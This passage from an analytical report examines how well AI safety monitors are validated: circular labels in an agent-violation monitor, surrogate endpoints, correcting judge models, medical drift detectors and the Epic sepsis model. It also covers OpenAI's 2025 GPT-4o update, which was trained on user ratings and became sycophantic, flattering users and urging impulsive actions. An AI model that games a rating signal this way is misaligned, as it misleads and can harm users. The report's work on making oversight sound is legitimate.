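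The monitor works out the same situation in the same way, then looks up how often agents in that situation, doing that type of task, soon reached a violation. The test is largely circular because the monitor uses a rule's inputs to predict when the rule will apply. The researchers reviewed a sample of labels and found that the rules had been applied correctly, but they note that the labels can't show whether an agent removed confidential details before sending an email. An agent that did so would still count as having leaked data. All 100 traces of research and communication tasks were labeled "violation", and some of those emails may have been harmless.

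The circular labels also affect the comparison with other monitors. A Claude Haiku judge that examined each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe traces. Its score fell whenever its output differed from the rules, even if it had correctly classified an email as harmless.

A much simpler rule that flagged tasks by type, without looking at what the agent did, would have done about as well as the monitor. Across all 357 traces, 80% of data-handling tasks and 100% of communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3–4% of tasks of the two technical types. Flagging every data-handling and communication task would have caught 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and flagged 20 of 171 safe traces (11.7%). The test set kept roughly the same mix of tasks and outcomes. If the mix was exactly the same, the rule would have flagged 36 of the 38 violations and 4 of the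 34 safe traces, the same counts as the monitor. The rule would also have raised the alarm before the agent's first step, while the monitor raised it an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

The published figures give little evidence that the monitor separates safe from unsafe behaviour within a type of task, though it might if it had better labels.

### A validation protocol

The health company can avoid most of these problems by planning its validation in advance. For the urgency monitor, it could take these steps:

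1. Name the outcome before looking at any scores. "A hospital admission within 48 hours for a condition that the chatbot said to treat at home" is specific enough to count, while "bad advice" is not.
2. Have people label the outcome without seeing the monitor's score. Flagged and unflagged conversations should arrive in one mixed pile, because a doctor who knows about an alarm may look harder for a mistake.
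3. Check a random sample of unflagged conversations. Otherwise nobody can tell how many harms the monitor missed.
4. Fix the alarm threshold and then test on later data. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each of 40 tasks about nine times and divided the runs between training and testing, so most test tasks had probably appeared in training too. Later data also bring new users and new versions of the chatbot.
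5. Include harmless changes as controls, such as a new writing style, a rush of hay fever questions in spring, or retraining on correct advice. The finance simulation lacked controls like these.
6. Compare the monitor with a trivial baseline, for example a program that flags every conversation in which someone mentions chest pain.
7. Report the lead time, which is the interval between the alarm and the harm, for all harmful cases. Missed cases count as no warning. If the company leaves them out, a monitor that catches only the easiest cases can look impressively fast.

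Lead times can be compared only between monitors with the same false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags every conversation at the first message always gives the longest warning. The company also has to know how much warning it needs. An alarm ten minutes before a user makes a dangerous decision doesn't help if the nurse takes an hour to respond.

Checking a sample of unflagged conversations can greatly change the estimate of a monitor's sensitivity. Suppose the monitor flags 500 of 100,000 conversations and doctors find that 100 of them led to harm. The positive predictive value is 20%. If the doctors stop there, the monitor seems to have caught every known case. Suppose they also check 2,000 of the 99,500 unflagged conversations and find four harmful ones. This suggests that the monitor missed about 199 cases, so its sensitivity is only about 33%. The estimate is imprecise because it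 relies on just four cases, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 65%. The company could improve it by checking more conversations that came close to the alarm threshold, as long as it weights each case correctly.

Alarms can also distort the outcomes used to judge them. If a nurse phones every flagged user and persuades some to go to hospital, the harm may never happen, and a correct alarm will look false. The company can avoid this by running the monitor on past conversations whose outcomes it already knows.

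### Does changing the score change the harm?

A monitor that passes this protocol may still be a poor guide to whether an update is safe. The protocol tests whether flagged conversations tend to end badly, but an update could reduce the number of flags without reducing the number of people who come to harm.

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades with surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour size for survival, because the real outcome takes too long or too many patients to measure. One surrogate that failed was the number of extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the beats. A randomised trial with more than 1,700 patients, run between 1986 and 1989, found that these drugs increased the death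 rate even though they suppressed the extra beats.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) uses "surrogate paradox" for cases like this, where a treatment looks good on the surrogate but harms patients. It also cites aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug for which the surrogate suggested a benefit that did not appear in the primary outcome.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, a test that finds no effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. Once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction:

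P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For the health company, the surrogate is the monitor's flag, the treatment is an update, and the outcome is delayed care. Suppose the update halves the share of conversations the monitor flags.

| | Old version | New version if the flag captures the whole effect | New version if bad advice only sounds better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 20% | 10% | 10% |
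| Delayed care after a flagged conversation | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Delayed care after an unflagged conversation | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Delayed care overall | 2.8% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

In the last column, the chatbot gives the same bad advice as before in more careful language, so the monitor no longer flags half of it. The flag still predicts harm within each version, because flagged users are several times as likely as unflagged users to get care late. But the update hasn't helped anyone. Prentice's criterion fails because the risk after an unflagged conversation depends on the version.

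*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives low statistical power as one of the main reasons the criterion is hard to test in a single trial. In the table's example, the company would need outcomes from about 2,300 unflagged conversations per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2%. If the rates were 1 and 2 in 10,000, it would need about 235,000 per version. Failing to find a difference wouldn't show that the criterion holds, since that requires an equivalence test.

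Even if the criterion holds, the surrogate may not cause the change in the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criterion ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, severe illness may cause users both to write confused messages that set off the monitor and to reach hospital late. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

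Researchers therefore often estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each of many trials, then check how well the first effect predicts the second across trials. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this approach to pre-release tests of language-model systems.

The health company could treat each update as a trial and randomly assign users to the old or the new version. Suppose that after 12 updates it finds that each 5-point fall in the urgency score goes with 2 extra cases of late treatment per 10,000 conversations on average, and that its predictions for a new update are accurate to within 3 cases. For a 5-point fall, it would then predict between 1 fewer case and 5 more. The score would have to fall by more than 7.5 points before the company could confidently predict any extra harm, a threshold that statisticians call the surrogate threshold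 effect.

To set a tolerance, the company needs the other end of the range. If it accepts at most 4 extra cases per 10,000, the largest safe fall is 2.5 points, because the expected increase of 1 plus the margin of 3 equals 4. This tolerance is based on what happened to users, unlike most tolerances in use.

It would still depend on new updates resembling the old ones. Once engineers start training the chatbot to raise its urgency score, the score may rise without any benefit to users. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* examines the same problem in medicine, where an earlier study measures both the surrogate and the outcome and a later one measures only the surrogate.

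### When the outcome labels are late or missing

Independent outcomes have errors too. Suppose half of all late treatments appear in the records within a month and the rest take longer. If the company compares April with March on the first of May, April will look safer only because fewer of its late treatments have been recorded. The company should give both months the same follow-up time.

Many harms are never recorded. This biases the estimate of a monitor's sensitivity if flagged and unflagged harms are not equally likely to be recorded, which is often the case. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 100 harms. The company investigates its alarms, so it learns of 80% of the flagged harms but only 20% of the others. It then knows of 40 flagged harms and 10 unflagged ones, and the monitor's sensitivity appears to be 80% instead of 50%.

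An audit can become less accurate when a model's guesses replace the true labels. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited a retrained model for explanations that had become more harmful. When the audit used the correct answer to each test question, 72% of its alarms were right and it found 81% of the harmful cases. When it used another model's answers instead, those figures fell to 58% and 69%.

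### When experts disagree

Clinicians may disagree about the same AI reply. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress, and any two experts agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI describes this as fair reliability.

If every reply has a right answer, and two experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, agreement in this range means each is right about 82–87% of the time. A perfect monitor would then seem wrong on about one reply in six when checked against a single expert. If each expert is right 85% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right about 94% of the time. But experts who trained in the same tradition may make the same mistakes, and some replies may have no right answer.

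Raw agreement also depends on how often experts choose each label. If two experts each call half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, so 74% agreement is a clear improvement. If they each call 20% undesirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 74% is only slightly better. A validation report should therefore include a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and show separately how often experts agree about the worst replies.

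OpenAI's clinicians are more independent than an automated judge, and they found 39–52% fewer undesired replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. But they were judging text, so their ratings don't measure whether fewer people harmed themselves.

### Correcting a judge model

If the health company uses a judge model's labels and knows the judge's error rates, it can estimate the true rate of harm with a formula from 1978, named after Rogan and Gladen:

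true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of replies, catches 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. The corrected rate of harmful replies is (5 − 3)/(80 − 3), or 2.6%, about half the raw 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For this judge, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 13%.

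The correction also adds uncertainty. If the false-positive rate is estimated from 3 wrong flags among 100 harmless replies, it could plausibly be as low as 0.6% or well above 5%, and the true rate of harm could then be anywhere from zero to 5.5%. In one example from Lee and colleagues, it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, which would still be far too wide for a rare harm.

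Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same error rates to test whether a system's failure rate is below a tolerance. They convert the tolerance into the share of replies that the judge would flag at that failure rate:

converted tolerance = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × tolerance

With the judge above and a tolerance of 3%, this gives a limit of 5.3% on the share of replies flagged. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty in the judge's labels and error rates. Suppose doctors label 1,000 random replies and find 20 harmful, and the judge labels another 10,000. If the accepted risk of wrongly approving a system is 5%, the system passes only if the judge flags at most about 4.3% of the 10,000. A system would need a true failure rate of about 1.6% or lower to have at least a 50% chance of passing.

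The company would do better to ignore the judge here. A test that used only the doctors' 1,000 labels would give the same chance to a system with a failure rate of 2.1%. According to the condition Feng and colleagues derive, this judge would help only if its false-positive rate fell below about 0.5%. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, good judges made the test more powerful, and methods based on prediction-powered inference usually did better still. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and that disagreement among human labellers needs a different model.

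Comparing versions adds the risk that the judge's error rates change along with the chatbot. Suppose the true rate of harm rises from 4% in March to 5% in April. The judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies in both months, but the new version writes so fluently that the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%. The judge therefore flags 5.1% of replies in March and 4.4% in April. If the company corrects both figures using March's error rates, it will conclude that harm fell from 4.0% to 3.1%.

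*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data, using exam questions with known answers. It measured a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models could rank the less accurate one higher with high confidence.

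The remedy is to collect new human labels for every version, which reduces the savings from using a judge. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the judge's scores for two sets of replies separately, using 48 human-checked examples for each. The interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, so it didn't show which set was better.

### Do safety benchmarks predict incidents?

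A safety benchmark is a standard set of test questions that developers use to compare models. The most direct way to validate one would be to check whether models with worse scores later cause more recorded incidents. Very few studies from 2025 and 2026, if any, do this.

The indirect evidence is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, criticises treating measures such as refusal rates as real-world outcomes, and notes that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

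In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers and found a gap between how useful safety benchmarks are meant to be and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. The developers said it was hard to get raters to agree about safety and to know whether results hold outside the test. Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are.

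*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that existing public benchmarks could already support conclusions about harms that occur often. Their sample sizes are usually too small to support conclusions about rare harms.

A study of incidents would need to count each model's conversations as well as its incidents, because a popular model will have more incidents than an obscure one even if it is safer. Its incidents will also get more news coverage. Another problem is that few models are widely used. With only ten to compare, the correlation between benchmark scores and incident rates would have to be stronger than about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderately useful benchmark.

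## What did medical AI show when alarms were checked against accuracy and patient outcomes?

Hospitals keep the kind of records that studies of chatbots lack. Staff write down diagnoses, treatments and deaths as part of patient care, whether or not an AI model made a prediction. Researchers can compare a model's alarms with these records, sometimes years later.

The records needed to check an alarm often arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation. Staff typically knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but a sepsis diagnosis took 3 to 14 days to reach the records, and a confirmed diagnosis in a specialist clinic took 2 to 8 weeks. Records also differ in how independent they are. A death needs no interpretation, but a diagnosis depends on which tests a doctor ordered, and an alarm may have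 prompted those tests.

### Chest X-rays in the first wave of COVID-19

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) treated the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. Its data were 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. The patients changed while the classifier stayed the same, so the drift was in the inputs.

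The researchers tried three detectors. One used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers. Another used only the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two. Each detector compared an older sample with a newer one using the MMD and a permutation test, the same tools auditors use on language models. None of them required the correct diagnoses.

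For the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later one. The combined detector raised an alarm some time after the first wave arrived and again some time after it ended. Radiologists could see the change too, because a once uncommon pattern of cloudy lungs was suddenly frequent and fewer people came in with other illnesses. But the classifier's AUC for telling X-rays with a condition from those without it, averaged over the 14 conditions, hardly changed.

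A stable AUC is only limited reassurance. In a related experiment, the overall measures changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions changed more. A program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports, and the pandemic may have changed how radiologists wrote them. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the AUC didn't measure whether the classifier helped to recognise it.

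Kore and colleagues then created artificial drift by adding extra patients of one kind to the newer sample. The combined detector raised an alarm when patients aged 18 to 35 replaced 5% of the sample, but patients over 65 had to replace 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. When they added men, samples of 4,000 images gave a p-value below 0.05 once the extra men made up 40% of the newer sample, but with 500 images the p-value never fell below 0.1. A large hospital can collect 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one needs months. Since the detector had detected COVID-19 with samples of 500, a small hospital might detect a pandemic but miss a gradual change in its patients.

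The researchers conclude that performance is a poor proxy for input drift and that hospitals should monitor both. One of their examples shows how drift can make a performance check misleading. A hospital's patients are 90% men, so each month it checks an alert on 90 men and 10 women. It finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the patients become 90% women and the hospital keeps the old sample, it will still measure 9%, although the true figure is now about 19%. (The paper gives 9.8% and 23%, which don't match its own counts.)

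The detector correctly identified a change in the X-rays, but its alarm gave no information about whether patients were getting worse diagnoses. A hospital that switched off the classifier at every such alarm might have lost a useful tool during a pandemic.

### Alarms about changes the model ignores

A newer experiment shows how an alarm can be statistically correct and still have nothing to do with a model's answers. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, studied two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each one turns an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and calculates its outputs as

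z = Wh + b

where W and b are fixed weights. If the researchers add a change δ for which Wδ = 0, the outputs stay exactly the same. For instance, if the only output were the sum of two numbers, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 would have no effect on it. The study analysed five of the outputs, and 1,019 of the 1,024 independent directions in h leave all five unchanged.

The researchers made six such changes, all of which left every classifier output the same. A monitor tracking the classifiers' internal numbers raised an alarm for all six changes, while one tracking the outputs raised none.

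The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or rotation. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The researchers measured harm with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the truth. The shift in average predicted probability was the best guide to how much this score would worsen, while the internal signals did no better than a constant guess based on the average harm in other conditions. But when the researchers defined harm as a fall in AUC, one of the internal signals predicted it best, so a hospital has to decide which kind of error matters before it can choose a monitor.

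Both classifiers scored below the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. The team kept them but withdrew any claim about clinical safety. The image changes were artificial, and "harm" meant a worse score, with no patients involved.

### Drift alarms compared with deaths

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals to build a model that predicts each day whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Death in hospital is an outcome that needs no interpretation. A detector compared the model's outputs for different groups and periods without using data on who had died. The researchers then checked whether the predictions had become less accurate.

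Some alarms coincided with lower accuracy. At one hospital, the detector flagged a change in the numbers of two common blood tests, and the AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. At two other hospitals, the detector found no shift when the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also found none when the researchers compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, although it found one in April 2020 when they used two-week windows.

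Whether the model seemed to get better or worse again depended on the measure. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07, but a second measure, which depends more on how many of the model's positive predictions are right, fell by 0.26.

Subasri and colleagues also report that, during the pandemic, retraining the model after each drift alarm raised its AUC by 0.44 compared with not retraining it. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the model without retraining must have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Such poor performance is hard to reconcile with the detector having detected no overall shift, so the figure needs confirmation. The study shares several authors and a hospital group with the X-ray study, and it examined too few shifts to show what share of drift alarms precede a loss of accuracy.

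Kopanitsa's four systems ran unchanged for 18 to 24 months, so their results cover a longer period. The table gives each system's AUC and calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the predicted risks are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 5% would have an actual risk of about 11%.

| System predicts | AUC: before use, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before use, first six months, later |
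|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| A diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first two systems, the slope had clearly fallen before the AUC changed much, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have learned of the problem months late. In the scan system, however, the AUC started to fall as early as the slope.

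Kopanitsa found that the slope tended to be lower when more input data were missing or late. Changes in patients' demographics were only weakly associated with it. Missing inputs are easy to count the same day, without waiting for outcomes, so they could give an early warning. However, this is a single-author observational study of one organisation, and it can't show that missing data caused the decline.

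### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known check of a medical alarm against patient records concerned sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In 2018 Epic, which makes hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong and co-authors published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer. According to the summary in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model was less accurate than earlier reports had suggested. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. It detected 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alarms were correct (its positive predictive value).

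At those rates, for every 100 patients who develop sepsis, the model catches 33 and misses 67. It also produces about 275 alarms, of which 242 are false. Staff who check eight patients to find one with sepsis may start to ignore the alarm, and the 67 missed patients may look safer than they are.

The sepsis model raises alarms about individual patients, while a drift detector raises alarms about a whole system, but both need checking against a separate record. Hospitals had used the sepsis model on a large scale before outsiders checked its alarms this way.

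Other teams also tested the first version. For example, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

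Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. It addressed several criticisms of the first version, including its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alarm based on that order may come too late to help. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version at three sites.

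*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It set the alarm threshold at each site to target 60% sensitivity.

| | First version, 2021 study | First version, 2026 study | Second version, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
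| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% (fixed) | 60% (fixed) |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and the results support Epic's own figures. It also did well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But most alarms are still false. If every score above the threshold counts as an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within 12 hours. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity also varied from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

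The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model isn't reliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model catches none of them, it catches only about 42% of all cases there.

The outcome record isn't fully independent of the alarms either. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to do both. Some alarms may therefore have counted as correct partly because they prompted these steps, while untreated sepsis was not counted at all. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point out that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the new version was introduced. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version was already raising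 alarms before then.

### When a correct alarm looks false

Acting on an alarm can also distort the record in the opposite direction, because timely treatment can make a correct alarm look false, just as a nurse's phone calls could for the health company. Machine learning researchers call this performativity, meaning that a prediction changes the outcome it was meant to predict.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients a month, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. The treatment would prevent three-quarters of these cases. Staff treat 80 of the flagged patients, chosen without regard to how ill they are. Of the 32 treated patients who would have deteriorated, 8 still do, along with 8 of the 20 untreated patients. The hospital records 16 correct alarms out of 100 instead of 40. The other columns show what might happen later.

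| | First month | Staff trust the model more | The model gets worse and staff lose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Patients treated | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| Actually deteriorate | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 16% | 10% | 17% |

In the second case, the model is as good as before and more patients benefit from it, but its apparent predictive value falls. A monitor that tracked this value would raise a false alarm. In the third case, the true predictive value halves but the apparent value rises slightly, so the same monitor would miss a dangerous change.

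The same effect could explain part of the decline in Kopanitsa's systems. If staff successfully treat the patients with the highest scores, fewer of them deteriorate than the model predicted, and the calibration slope falls. The differences between the systems fit this explanation but don't prove it. The slope fell further in the two acute-care systems, where staff could act before the outcome occurred, than in the system for outpatient diagnoses, which treatment can't prevent.

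### Monitoring a model that changes its own outcomes

Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, has proposed several remedies with colleagues, including some at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

One approach is to check the model only on untreated patients, because their outcomes show what happens without treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that these patients mostly have low predicted risks, so the model's overall accuracy on them is misleading. They instead compare patients with the same predicted risk over time. This works if doctors' decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts.

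The method can also work if doctors use unrecorded information, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose 30% of patients with a certain score would deteriorate without treatment, but doctors treat those who look sickest, so only 20% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If the rate among untreated patients rises to 27% and the bias is still 10 points, the share of all patients with that score who would deteriorate without treatment must have risen to 37%. The method fails if doctors get better at spotting the sickest patients, because the bias then grows and can hide a real rise. It also has little statistical power if doctors trust the model so much that they leave hardly any high-risk patients untreated.

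*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can offer a follow-up appointment after five days. If the hospital assigns appointments at random with known probabilities, it can divide the count in each treatment group by the probability of being assigned to that group. In the first month of the sepsis example, 8 untreated patients deteriorated, and each flagged patient had a 20% chance of going untreated. Dividing 8 by 0.2 gives 40, the correct number of flagged patients who would have deteriorated without treatment. With only 20 untreated patients, though, the 95% interval runs from 19 to 64. Randomising appointments may be acceptable, but withholding antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis would be hard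 to justify.

If doctors decide freely, the hospital can estimate how likely each patient was to receive treatment and use those estimates in the same way. It must first observe how doctors respond to the model, and it must record everything that influences their decisions. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving each treatment. This last condition is more likely to fail when the model is accurate, because doctors then follow it more closely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of work on performativity, states more generally that this kind of monitoring works only if the model's causal effect can be identified from the data.

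**One check is for overconfident predictions.** The model predicts a separate risk for each treatment, and the hospital compares each prediction with what happened to patients who received that treatment. An alarm means that the predictions for some group are more extreme than the true rate by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, a prediction of 80% would be too extreme if the true rate were 75%. This check needs no estimated probabilities, but unless treatment is randomised, it still assumes that doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment are on record. An alarm may also mean that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

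The 2023 paper compares these options in 12 simulated settings where patients' risks suddenly rise. Tracking the observed predictive value without correcting for feedback was the fastest method when everyone's risk rose, partly because the feedback had already pushed the figure down, but it was among the slowest in some other settings. Of the methods that corrected for feedback, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most powerful. Randomisation sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up. The simulations covered one kind of model, and Feng and colleagues recommend that hospitals run their own simulations before choosing a method.

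### The FDA's request for comment

The FDA has started to ask about these problems in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World* (2025), a request for comments published on 30 September 2025 and open until 1 December (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The FDA asks how companies and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in practice, and how they find and manage "performance drift, such as detecting changes in input and output". It says the request builds on a November 2024 meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee. The request imposes no duties, and the FDA states that it does not set out proposed or final expectations.

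Reviews published since the comment period closed suggest that the FDA would have little evidence for a detailed rule. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, which covers 25 earlier reviews, found that much of the literature consists of concepts and frameworks, with little long-term evidence from systems in use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also describes the direct evidence on monitoring live systems as limited. Under a rule that only required hospitals to detect changes in inputs and outputs, the Mississauga hospital would have received an alarm in 2020 but would still have had to find out whether its patients were getting worse diagnoses.

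## What did failures of chatbots and agents reveal about the monitors in place?

Chatbot developers rarely learn what happened to their users, so they have nothing like a hospital's record of deaths. When their monitors miss a change, the evidence usually comes from customer complaints, tests run by outsiders, or staff reading through what an agent did. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of changes they missed or misjudged. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, but the accounts give dates, causes and test results that nobody else could supply.

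### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

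The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, the tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, including those about behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares its results with the old version's. Users seemed to like the new version. Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no test in its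 release process measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

The A/B test was partly circular because the model had been trained partly to earn good ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Including more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result, without fixing this problem. The ratings were a surrogate for whether the chatbot was good for people, and the update could raise them without benefiting anyone.

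Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that users noticed the change by the weekend. One Reddit user wrote that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI was also watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

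OpenAI needed about three days to recognise the problem and five to remove the update. The delay may have been longer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so the problem may have started with an earlier one. The product had 500 million weekly users, so even a few days was a long exposure.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. It promised better training and system prompts, wider user testing before release, and more evaluations. In a longer account on 2 May, it made more specific promises to add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even if the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to staff testers, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

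This change was more than a loss of quality. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the updated model as endorsing harmful statements, and OpenAI raised concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. The update very probably raised the risk of harm, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how often the model gave dangerous encouragement or reports whether anyone acted on it.

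### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A few months later, Anthropic had three faults in the systems that run its Claude models, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). None of them involved retraining.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | Worse replies from Sonnet 4, for 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour | Fix began on 4 September |
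| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters and errors in code from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September at the latest |
| A compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | Sometimes discarded the most probable word fragment in Haiku 3.5, and possibly in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku, 12 September for Opus 3 |

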